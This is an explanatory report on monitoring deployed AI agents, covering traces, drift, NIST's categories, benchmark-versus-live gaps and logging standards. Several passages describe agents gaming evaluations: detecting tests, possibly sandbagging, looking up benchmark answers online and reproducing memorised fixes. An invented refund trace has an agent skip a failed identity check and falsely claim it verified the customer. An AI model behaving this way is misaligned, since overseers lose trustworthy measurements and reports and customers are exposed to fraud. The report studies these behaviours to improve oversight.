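# Monitoring AI Agents After Release: Measurement, Drift and Lifecycle Governance

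## What monitoring after release means, and why agents make it harder

Post-deployment monitoring of AI agents is the measurement of how these systems behave once people use them for real work. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. Such actions include running code, calling outside services and sending messages to other agents, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. An agent is built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and carries out the actions the model requests. Changing the tools or permissions therefore produces a different agent, even if the model stays the same. For that reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals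 for AI agents*, an engineering guide, treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and harness together.

Each run of an agent can leave a trace, which is an ordered record of its instructions, messages, tool calls, results and errors. Traces are useful both before and after release. Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing developers do, mostly in controlled environments, before anyone puts the system to real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the post-deployment period as starting when a system goes into at least partial working operation. It counts any measurement as monitoring, whether or not it is continuous. By these definitions, a pilot with two hundred customers already calls for monitoring, and a quarterly review of fifty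 cases counts as monitoring. A survey of how many firms have adopted AI does not count, because it measures the market rather than the system.

Someone also has to decide what to do with the measurements. Lifecycle governance assigns duties and decisions about a system from its design through release and updates to its retirement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats monitoring as a separate stage of that lifecycle, in which people observe, assess and correct an agent in its live environment, and notes that EU law makes such monitoring a condition of compliance for high-risk systems. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) illustrates the process with a small trial. Six agents entered a registry as drafts, closed to traffic, and each answered five prompts. Agents that met the thresholds went forward for human sign-off, and four were published.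 The two that ran on Amazon's Nova Pro model stayed one step short of publication because they scored only 0.22 for helpfulness in conversations of several turns. Published agents had to be re-evaluated every seven days. Thirty prompts cannot establish that an agent is reliable, but most proposals in this area follow the same sequence of steps.

### One refund, from request to payment

In an invented but ordinary case, a retailer runs a customer-service agent that reads orders and issues refunds, handling 100,000 cases a month. A customer writes that her £38 kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back.

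The agent first has to recognise the message as a refund request. The retailer can measure how long the first reply takes and how often the agent misreads what a customer wants. Next the agent calls a tool to verify the customer's identity, which should happen before any order data reaches the model. Then it reads the order, where a measurement could catch a timeout, an out-of-date record or the wrong order. It looks up the refund policy, and the retailer can compare the reason the agent gives with the text the tool returned. The refund call is the easiest step for a program to check. The amount should equal the price paid and fall within the agent's limit, and there should be only one refund. Finally the agent writes to the customer and closes the ticket. A grader (a person, program or language model that labels behaviour against a stated criterion) can judge whether the message was clear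 and civil. Some of the most informative measurements come days or weeks later, when the retailer learns whether the money arrived, whether she had to write again, or whether the claim was false.

Anthropic's engineering guide contains a very similar made-up case. Its checks require that the agent verified identity, processed a refund of no more than $100 and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns. A language model grades empathy, clarity and whether the reply rests on the policy that the agent retrieved. A separate check covers the state of the ticket and the refund, because an agent's closing message is weak evidence of what it did. For example, a flight-booking agent can announce a booking when the database holds no reservation. The guide's case is a test whose author knows the right result in advance, but nobody has written down the right result for the cracked kettle. The guide lists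 this lack of ground truth for grading as a drawback of monitoring in live use.

The retailer's systems will probably log most of these events anyway, but monitoring also requires a question about those events, a criterion for judging the answer and something to compare it with. "The agent made 71,000 refund calls in March" comes straight from a log. "In March 0.6% of refunds went out before an identity check, against 0.2% in February" is a monitoring result, and the percentages are prevalences, meaning shares of runs in which a given behaviour occurred. The comparison also requires the retailer to know which agent produced each figure. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues for its own four-phase scheme on the grounds that monitoring without prior registration and validation has no baseline and no agreed identity for the thing it monitors. If the retailer switched models on 1 March without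 recording it, the two percentages describe two different agents. Logs can also miss failures. If the agent wrongly talks a customer out of a refund, there is no refund event to log.

### From software operations to agents

Engineers were monitoring live software long before AI agents existed. According to Rao and colleagues, software teams were converging by 2008 on DevOps, which joins development to operations and automates testing all the way to release. MLOps later did the same for machine-learning models, with automated release pipelines and checks on whether a model's performance holds up. Firms have since proposed LLMOps and AgentOps for generative systems. Adoption lags behind in at least one area. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that automate data-science work, found that these agents cover deployment and monitoring less than any other stage of that work.

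The older tools are still useful to the retailer. DevOps tooling would show that the payment service is up and answers quickly, and MLOps tooling might show that this month's messages look unlike last month's. But the agent refunded the kettle to the wrong person quickly and without an error code, and neither kind of tool would reveal that mistake.

### What agents add to the problem

Length is the most obvious difference. Suppose the kettle case takes eight steps and each goes right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others. About 96% of cases would then have no faults, but some 3,900 a month would have at least one. Real steps are not independent, which makes the results harder to predict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 50-step run in which a shift too small to notice at step 2 leads to a qualitatively different result at the end. It also describes failures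 in which every step looks reasonable. Similarly, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a sequence of actions can break a rule even when no single action does. The refund agent may change the email address on an account when a customer asks, and it may send a refund to a new card. If it does both within ten minutes on an account that has been inactive for two years, it may be helping a thief, but a check that scores each tool call separately would pass both.

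An agent's outputs can also vary when nothing else changes. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, according to Anthropic's guide. So if the retailer replays the kettle case and the agent handles it well, that is weak evidence about what went wrong the first time. Tools add more variation, since a search or database call may return something different on the second run.

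An agent's actions also have direct effects. A mistaken refund moves money, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if someone acts on it. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by users of its public programming interface, Anthropic classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible. That figure needs some care because Claude classified the calls one at a time and could not tell real use from tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and no more than a few percent came from customer service. The share of consequential actions must be far higher than average for an agent whose job is to pay people, so the low overall figure is of little use in judging the retailer's risk.

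The agent also keeps changing after release. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists prompts, policies, workflows and skills (reusable packages of instructions) among the parts that teams keep refining while the agent is in use. A note that the agent saves to memory from one case can alter how it treats the next. Some agents can even write new tools or edit their own prompts, although *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* says that most agents in businesses today cannot. The underlying model changes too. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and heard that a newer model can break a working agent, since prompts and tests are tuned to the old model's behavior. One team kept legacy models running beside the new ones for this reason. Such changes over time, in the system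 or its conditions, are called drift.

Several firms usually own the parts of an agent system. The retailer might rent the model from one company, buy the harness from a second and send payments through a third. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot reliably link its customers' separate requests into whole agent sessions. The model's developer therefore sees a request to refund £38 but perhaps not the conversation a minute earlier, and it cannot see whether an employee reviewed the refund afterwards. Using more than one agent splits the record further. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that each agent's log can be legible even when no single log contains the reasoning that led to a decision.

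*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents produce intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them, which limits human review as a remedy. The refund agent shows this problem even though its traces are fairly short. At three minutes a trace, reading all 100,000 cases would take 5,000 hours a month, the full working time of about thirty people.

Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, and 68% of those who answered for a deployed system reported at most ten steps before a human stepped in. Human checking was the most common method of evaluation, at 74%, though only 31 respondents answered that question. Teams had mostly kept their agents manageable by limiting them to short, fixed workflows. The sample drew heavily on the researchers' own networks and dates from 2025, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that 50-step runs were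 the exception at the time, and that a retailer can make monitoring easier by giving its agent less freedom. However, between October 2025 and January 2026, the very longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds.

### What NIST collected

The NIST report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is an attempt to organize these difficulties. It draws on three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. (The attendance listed for the three sessions, 33, 26 and 157, adds up to 216, but the appendix on method gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme from notes, because nobody recorded the sessions. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the report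 presents what experts think. It does not test any method of monitoring, so readers cannot learn from it which method works.

Its six categories are a useful checklist all the same. Applied to the refund agent, they come out roughly as follows.

| Category in NIST AI 800-4 | What it asks | What the retailer might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds with the right order, the right amount and a prior identity check |
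| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times, failed calls to the payment service |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | How often customers misunderstand a decision or ask for a person |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Clusters of near-identical false claims, messages that try to override the refund limit |
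| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Refusals that conflict with consumer law, card numbers left in traces |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether customers who write poor English get fewer refunds |

The categories overlap, as the report acknowledges. For example, giving a refund to someone who has stolen an account is a failure of both functionality and security. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that research may be neglecting human factors. That seems plausible, though a count of comments at three workshops is weak evidence.

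The report's list of challenges separates gaps, which are neglected areas, from barriers, which are known obstacles. Several apply to every category. There are no trusted standards for methods and tools, and attendees were often unsure what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. Common standards are hard to write because good measures depend on the use. For example, the timing of an identity check matters a great deal for refunds but is irrelevant to an agent that tidies code. Detailed records also raise privacy problems, since the trace that would show whether the agent treated the kettle customer fairly also holds her address and purchase history. Firms have little incentive to share what they find about incidents. Vendors, under competitive pressure to move fast, add features faster than their customers can arrange to monitor them. Money and qualified staff are short, and attendees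 singled out long agent tasks as a cost problem.

Other items belong to a single category. Under functionality, the report lists missing baselines and thresholds, the difficulty of detecting drift, the difficulty of tracking performance over long periods, and the scarcity of reliable labels for live cases. The last of these is probably the most serious for the refund agent. To report that 0.6% of refunds were wrong, the retailer has to know which ones were wrong, and finding out takes an expert's time or means waiting weeks for a complaint. Similarly, a team whose agent prepares insurance approvals told Pan and colleagues that it learned of errors through financial losses and delayed approvals. Under operations, the main barrier is that logs are scattered across distributed systems. Customer feedback is of limited help because pop-up surveys tend to draw replies only from unhappy people.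 Under security, the report raises the possibility that a model behaves differently when it can detect monitoring.

Other questions had no agreed answer, including who should do the monitoring and how often. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one attendee asked. For the retailer, the answer probably depends on the measurement. A program can compare every refund with the price paid before the money leaves, at almost no cost, but only a sample of whole traces can be read carefully.

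## Why test scores and behaviour in use differ

Suppose the retailer's refund agent handled 90% of its test cases correctly before release. Five differences between testing and live use could make its success rate with real customers lower or higher than that.

| Source of the gap | What it might look like for the refund agent | Effect on the test score |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | The tests are mostly about broken goods, while many customers write about parcels that never arrived | Too high if live cases are harder, too low if they are easier |
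| Different standard of success | The tests check the amount refunded but not whether the customer agreed to it | Too high if the tests check too little, too low if they reject good results |
| People and a live environment | Customers word requests oddly, and staff catch some of the agent's mistakes | Too high if the tests are tidier than real use, too low if people correct errors |
| Variation between runs | The same request succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday | Right on average, but one run can err either way, and the average overstates how often the agent succeeds every time |
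| Recognising the test | The agent takes more care when it detects a test, or finds the answers | Usually too high |

### Different tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so the score depends on which tasks its authors chose. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent's overall success rate is 35%. With the proportions swapped, the same agent would score 65%.

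Differences between real sets of tasks can also be large. Milletarì and Kundu analysed results for one model, Qwen-3.8-27b, in five simulated business settings of about 100 tasks each. Its average success rate ranged from 46% in consulting services to 64% in retail. Further training raised the average in all five settings. In banking support the average rose by 14.5 percentage points, but the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls are probably noise, but a bank whose customers mostly sent requests like those 28 could have found the model worse after the training.

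Running the same tests more often does not solve this problem. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score in Milletarì and Kundu's model is

τ²/M + q/(NM)

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and q is the average variance of a single run. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Anyone who treated the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks would have reported 2.5 points. Even the larger figure assumes that the tasks are a random draw from the work the agent will meet, which is unlikely for a hand-written test set.

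Coding offers a well-known case. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a project's code and a description of a reported issue, and must write a patch that passes a set of automated tests. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Whale Alert's news summary *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that models that scored about 70% on the older benchmark scored about 23% on the newer one's public tasks. Memorised answers may explain part of that drop, but a company choosing a coding agent would have drawn very different conclusions from the two scores.

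The closest match to the refund agent's work is a simulated online computer-parts shop built by the company Surge AI. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks there, written by people with experience of the job. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. Several models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", got no results because the database spelled it as one word, and told the customer that the shop did not carry those cards. GPT-5 did not classify a parent's refund request as a return, even though the parent had mentioned that the package had arrived.

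A 40% failure rate probably overstates what a shop would see in ordinary traffic. Ritchie and colleagues chose tasks to be challenging as well as realistic, and a language model graded the answers. Newer models have since appeared. A test set like this is more useful for finding which requests cause failures than for predicting what share of customers will experience them.

### What counts as success

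METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how far passing the tests differs from satisfying the people who maintain a project. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to code.) METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 that had passed the automated tests and 31 that had failed. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: three earlier versions of Claude, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

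The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal about what is ready to merge. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

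After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some rejected patches were merely verbose or ignored the project's style, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue. The test score therefore greatly overestimated how much of the work a project could use unchanged.

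METR also found that the gap was growing by almost 10 points a year, but that result is fragile. When the analysis includes only models that led the field at their release, the figure falls to about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

The study differed somewhat from real review. The maintainers could not run their usual automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. The models are at least a year old, so the size of the gap for today's coding agents is unknown.

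Tests can also be too strict. Whale Alert reports that OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that a model repeatedly failed, and found 59.4% of them flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required particular function names that the task never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features. A correct patch could fail for either reason, which makes the score too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro.

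Those flawed tasks number about 82, so at least about 16% of the benchmark is flawed, even if the other 362 tasks are all sound. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, once estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged the original fix for every issue. But merging shows only that the original fix was acceptable, and the tests may still reject a different fix that is just as good.

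The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict and others were vague or misleading, and OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. Both benchmarks took their tasks from real software projects, where the tests were written to check one particular fix.

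The audits and METR's study measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI looked at tasks that a model kept failing and counted those whose tests could reject a good patch. METR counted rejected patches that a maintainer would have accepted, and found only one such case in the 27 issues it checked. Most patches that failed were probably wrong, even where the test was also flawed. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. METR's main analysis assumes that the tests never reject a good patch, but its results changed little when it corrected for the rate it observed. For the models it studied, lenient tests therefore seem to have mattered more than strict ones. Strict tests will probably matter more as models improve, because broken tasks will then make up more of the remaining failures.

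Customer-service tests have both problems too. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), agents handle returns, exchanges and flight bookings. A program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct result, and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so an agent can also fail after acting correctly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only the remaining 26 tasks, on which accuracy was significantly higher than on the full set.

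### People and a live environment

The customers in τ-bench are language models, each following a script that fixes who the customer is and what they want, so that only one outcome is right. One script adds realistic detail by describing its customer as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". But a real customer, like the woman with the cracked kettle, has no script. She may give the wrong order number, accept a replacement and then change her mind, or stop replying halfway through.

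Rabanser and colleagues tested a few such disturbances on 15 models. They reworded each task five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and data formats that the tools used. Most models performed well despite the failures and format changes, but rewording caused more trouble. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the same team's results website, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy after rewording. A test set with one tidy phrasing per request will therefore give some agents too high a score.

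The test environment can also lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to the model. A Princeton team found that its harness lacked a software component for opening spreadsheets, so the agent failed every task that came with an Excel file. The score was too low until the team fixed this.

Benchmark pass rates don't include the time people spend explaining a task to an agent, then reading and repairing its work. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. METR suggests that the later study of maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since many patches that pass tests still need work.

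The trial measured the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown it found is weak evidence of how current tools affect developers. METR's later follow-up cannot settle the question, because it ran into selection problems. An experiment of this kind compares work done with and without AI, so it needs developers who are willing to do some of their tasks without AI. Those who gain most from the tools have the strongest reason to refuse, or to withhold the tasks they most want help with. If they do, the results understate how useful AI is.

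People can also make an agent perform better than its test score suggests by correcting its mistakes and limiting what it can do. The best evidence on how common this is comes from a survey by Pan and colleagues. Of the 306 practitioners who responded, 86 had a system in production or pilot use. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 had an agent in production and 6 had a pilot.

Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a predefined sequence of tasks. The insurance team's agent, for example, looks up a patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but cannot change the overall plan. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, and it kept the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment. Other teams gave agents read-only access, ran rule-based checks on the agents' changes, or limited agents to the permissions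 of the employee using them. Just over half of the surveyed systems served a company's own employees, where mistakes do less harm and experts are readily available. The retailer could apply the same idea by having its agent draft refunds above £50 for an employee to approve.

With these limits in place, a test of the agent working alone can underestimate how well the whole service performs. It can also underestimate the cost, since the people who check the agent's work have to be paid.

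Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers, so they had no benchmark score to compare with live behaviour. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions of a system to different users. One reason Pan and colleagues heard was that regulated fields lack public data, and two teams had spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another came from a supplier of voice agents, which found that every client had different tools and local ways of speaking, so no standard test fitted them all. Among surveyed teams, 39% compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said that no meaningful comparison existed. All the interviewed teams that used a language model as a grader also used human reviewers. Two of them sent experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the confident ones.

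The survey is useful for learning why teams constrain their agents, but less useful for estimating how many do. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and the researchers recruited survey respondents partly through events connected with the University of California, Berkeley. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varied widely between figures. The study also set out to examine successful deployments, so agents that failed and disappeared are largely missing. Without them, nobody can tell whether short workflows explain why some agents succeeded and others failed.

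### Variation between repeated runs

An average success rate does not show how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k makes sense for code, where a program can test several attempts and keep one that works, but not for refund requests, where the customer cannot choose the best of several attempts.

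To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task several times and counts the successes. The estimate is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With four successes in five runs, for example, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that squaring the observed success rate of 80%, which gives 64%, overestimates pass^2 on average.

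Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time can have very different values of pass^k, the probability of succeeding on all k attempts at a task. If one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If the other always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. Evaluators therefore have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because the overall success rate doesn't determine it.

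Under either pattern, 10,000 of the retailer's 100,000 monthly cases would fail, but the remedies differ. If the failures all involve, say, orders paid for with gift cards, the retailer can send those orders to staff. If they are scattered at random across ordinary requests, the retailer can't identify them with a simple rule and needs to check each refund.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified by running each combination of three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings ten times. One agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 0.5% in all five. This agent evidently has some tasks it can almost always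 do and many others where success depends on luck.

A whole benchmark score also varies from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the highest and lowest of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points could therefore be due to chance. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which is supposed to remove random choices from its output, did not prevent this. Small differences in computation still occur, and runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different strategies. A single run is as likely to score below the true average as above it, but publishing the best of several runs overstates the score.

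In a wider study of reliability, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task. The tasks were the 26 sound airline cases and the 165 in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web and working with files. The study's twelve measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to disturbances, predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded) and safety.

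The study's score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 when all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 when half succeed. Because an agent that always fails scores 1, the score is only useful alongside accuracy. On the Princeton tracker, the least accurate agent solved 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while one with 71.1% accuracy scored 0.71. An early version of the study mistakenly set the score to zero for every task with mixed results, so figures quoted from that version are wrong.

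The paper's main conclusion is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only a little. Across the agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. This contrast arises partly because the overall score averages three areas, and one of them, robustness, was already between 0.84 and 0.99, so it had little room to rise. Predictability varies much more, from 0.43 to 0.84.

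The results for consistency are more persuasive. Newer models do not reliably beat older ones on both benchmarks, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. However, they used only one harness per benchmark, and results might differ with another. In the airline tests, the most common violation for all models was an incorrect charge or refund, although a language model judged the violations and there were only 26 tasks.

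Some failures recur on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work in several stages, gave each agent three attempts per task and required every decision to be right. On one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on about 11% of tasks. On another group, GPT-6 Astra either solved a task in all three attempts or failed it in all three. When results repeat like this, further runs add little information, but the tester learns which tasks not to give the agent.

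### Models that recognise tests

An agent may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and Rao and colleagues cite a case where models detected that they were under evaluation. If a model follows rules more carefully when it detects a test, its safety score will be too favourable. A model could also hold back on a test of dangerous abilities, so that the score understates what it can do. Detection alone does not prove that behaviour changes, so a tester has to compare the model's behaviour with and without the clues that it is being tested.

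Some clues that an agent is being tested are easy to find. When Princeton's team audited the harness it used for GAIA, it found that the paths of attached files included the benchmark's name and that the correct answers were in a folder the agent could open. In many cases the agent also went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answers. The team removed the name and the answers and blocked the common sites.

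A model can score well on a test by recalling or copying existing solutions. Whale Alert reports that OpenAI's audit found GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini reproducing the exact fixes for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data. The Decoder reports that some models copied solutions from a project's change history on SWE-bench Pro. This makes scores too high, because a real customer's complaint does not come with a stored solution.

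The retailer could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. If every customer in its test system is called "Test User" and every order costs exactly £10, the agent has plenty of evidence that no real money is at stake. Realistic names and prices would remove the obvious clues, but the retailer could not be sure that no others remained. A pass mark would also not show whether the agent had used a clue. An agent that looks up an answer can get the same score as one that works it out, but a record of the files and web pages each one opened would show the difference.

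## Recording what an agent does

The harness is usually the best place to record an agent's work, because nearly every model call and tool call passes through it. For each call, the harness can record the start and end times, the input, the result and any error. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, calls such a record a span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes between running an agent, calling a model and executing a tool. Each span has its own identifier and, unless it is the first, the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. The spans of one run therefore form a tree, called a trace.

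### The kettle refund as a trace

Suppose the retailer's identity service is briefly down when the customer with the cracked kettle writes in. The trace might look like this, with a few model calls left out.

| Span | Parent | Operation | What the span records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Run refund agent | Agent version 14, conversation 8812, 24 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | Call model | The model requests an identity check |
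| 3 | 1 | Tool: verify identity | Error: timeout after 5 seconds |
| 4 | 1 | Call model | The model requests the order |
| 5 | 1 | Tool: read order | Kettle, £38, delivered on Tuesday |
| 6 | 1 | Run policy sub-agent | Answer: damaged goods qualify for a refund |
| 7 | 6 | Tool: search policy | Text of the clause on damaged goods |
| 8 | 1 | Tool: issue refund | £38, accepted |
| 9 | 1 | Call model | "I've confirmed your details and refunded £38." |

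Span 3 shows that the identity check never finished. The agent read the order, paid the refund anyway, and told the customer it had confirmed her details. A check of only the closing message and the payment records would pass this run, because the message is civil and the right person received one refund of the right amount. The customer was genuine and has no reason to complain, so the retailer will not hear about the fault until an impostor gets a refund. A program could find every such run by searching for refunds with no successful identity check before them.

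The parent column matters most when one agent hands work to another. Span 7 belongs to the sub-agent, and its link to span 6 lets an engineer see which clause the answer was based on. If another company runs the sub-agent and its software does not pass the identifier along, the engineer can see the answer but not the clause. Guessing the missing link is risky because a busy service may have hundreds of runs open at once. AgentPProf, an analysis tool for agent traces, uses recorded identifiers where they exist and otherwise matches operations by whether their running times overlap, leaving doubtful links blank (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

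Their paper also shows that a single trace can miss a pattern that repeats across runs. Three attempts to set up a code server failed, using 489 operations and 4.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in total. AgentPProf divided each run into named stages and totalled each stage across the runs. The "diagnose authentication" stage took 46% of the tokens but only 21% of the operations. In all three runs, the agent kept trying variants of the same connection method and never fixed the login details. Grouping operations by type would not have revealed this, because 102 of the 105 authentication operations were labelled only "run", as were 97 unrelated operations. Zheng and colleagues built the tool and chose the example, and a language model named the stages, so the case shows that such patterns exist but not how often the tool finds them.

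### Storing the versions

Suppose these unchecked refunds began on 3 March. To explain the change, the retailer needs to know how the agent differed before and after that date.

The model's name is the simplest item to record, but it needs two fields. OpenTelemetry has one for the model that the harness requested, such as "gpt-4", and another for the model that responded, such as "gpt-4-0613". If a supplier moves the general name to a newer model, only the second field changes. The field for the supplier can be wrong because many companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so OpenTelemetry suggests using the model names and the server's address to help identify the system.

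The instructions, tools and permissions need versions too. If the harness used to block the order tool until the identity check succeeded, and an engineer removed that block on 3 March to speed up replies, the model and its instructions would be identical before and after the change. OpenTelemetry has a field for the agent's version, such as "1.0.0" or a date. One label can cover everything if the retailer changes it whenever any part changes and keeps a copy of the configuration each label refers to. Things that change without a release, such as the refund policy or notes in the agent's memory, need their own dates.

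### An unfinished standard

A shared format would let the retailer combine spans from its harness, its model supplier and its payment company. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the main attempt at one, but they keep changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added conventions for a widely used protocol that connects models to tools, and version 1.41 added a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning. In May 2026 all the conventions still had the status "Development", with no public date for a stable version. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August.

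OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep producing the old format by default and to offer the new one as an option. If the retailer moves only its payment tool to the new format, a search on the old field name will miss that tool's records, and a drop in recorded errors may only mean that the search missed some of them.

These conventions also make the text of messages and instructions optional. Leaving it out protects the customer's privacy and saves space, but hides some failures. Without the text, the trace would still show the timeout in span 3, but not the false claim in span 9.

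### Identifying the agent to outsiders

The identifier "conversation 8812" is meaningful only in the retailer's own records, so the payment company can't interpret it. If the payment company sees forty unusual refunds in an hour, it can tell which customer's access key the requests used, but not whether one agent or forty sent them.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. Asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer would create a new instance. The ID would also carry or link to further information, such as who runs the system, test results, past incidents, and any instances that created this one or that it created. An investigator who finds one harmful sub-agent could use the links between instances to trace the agent that launched it and any others that agent launched. The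 paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history.

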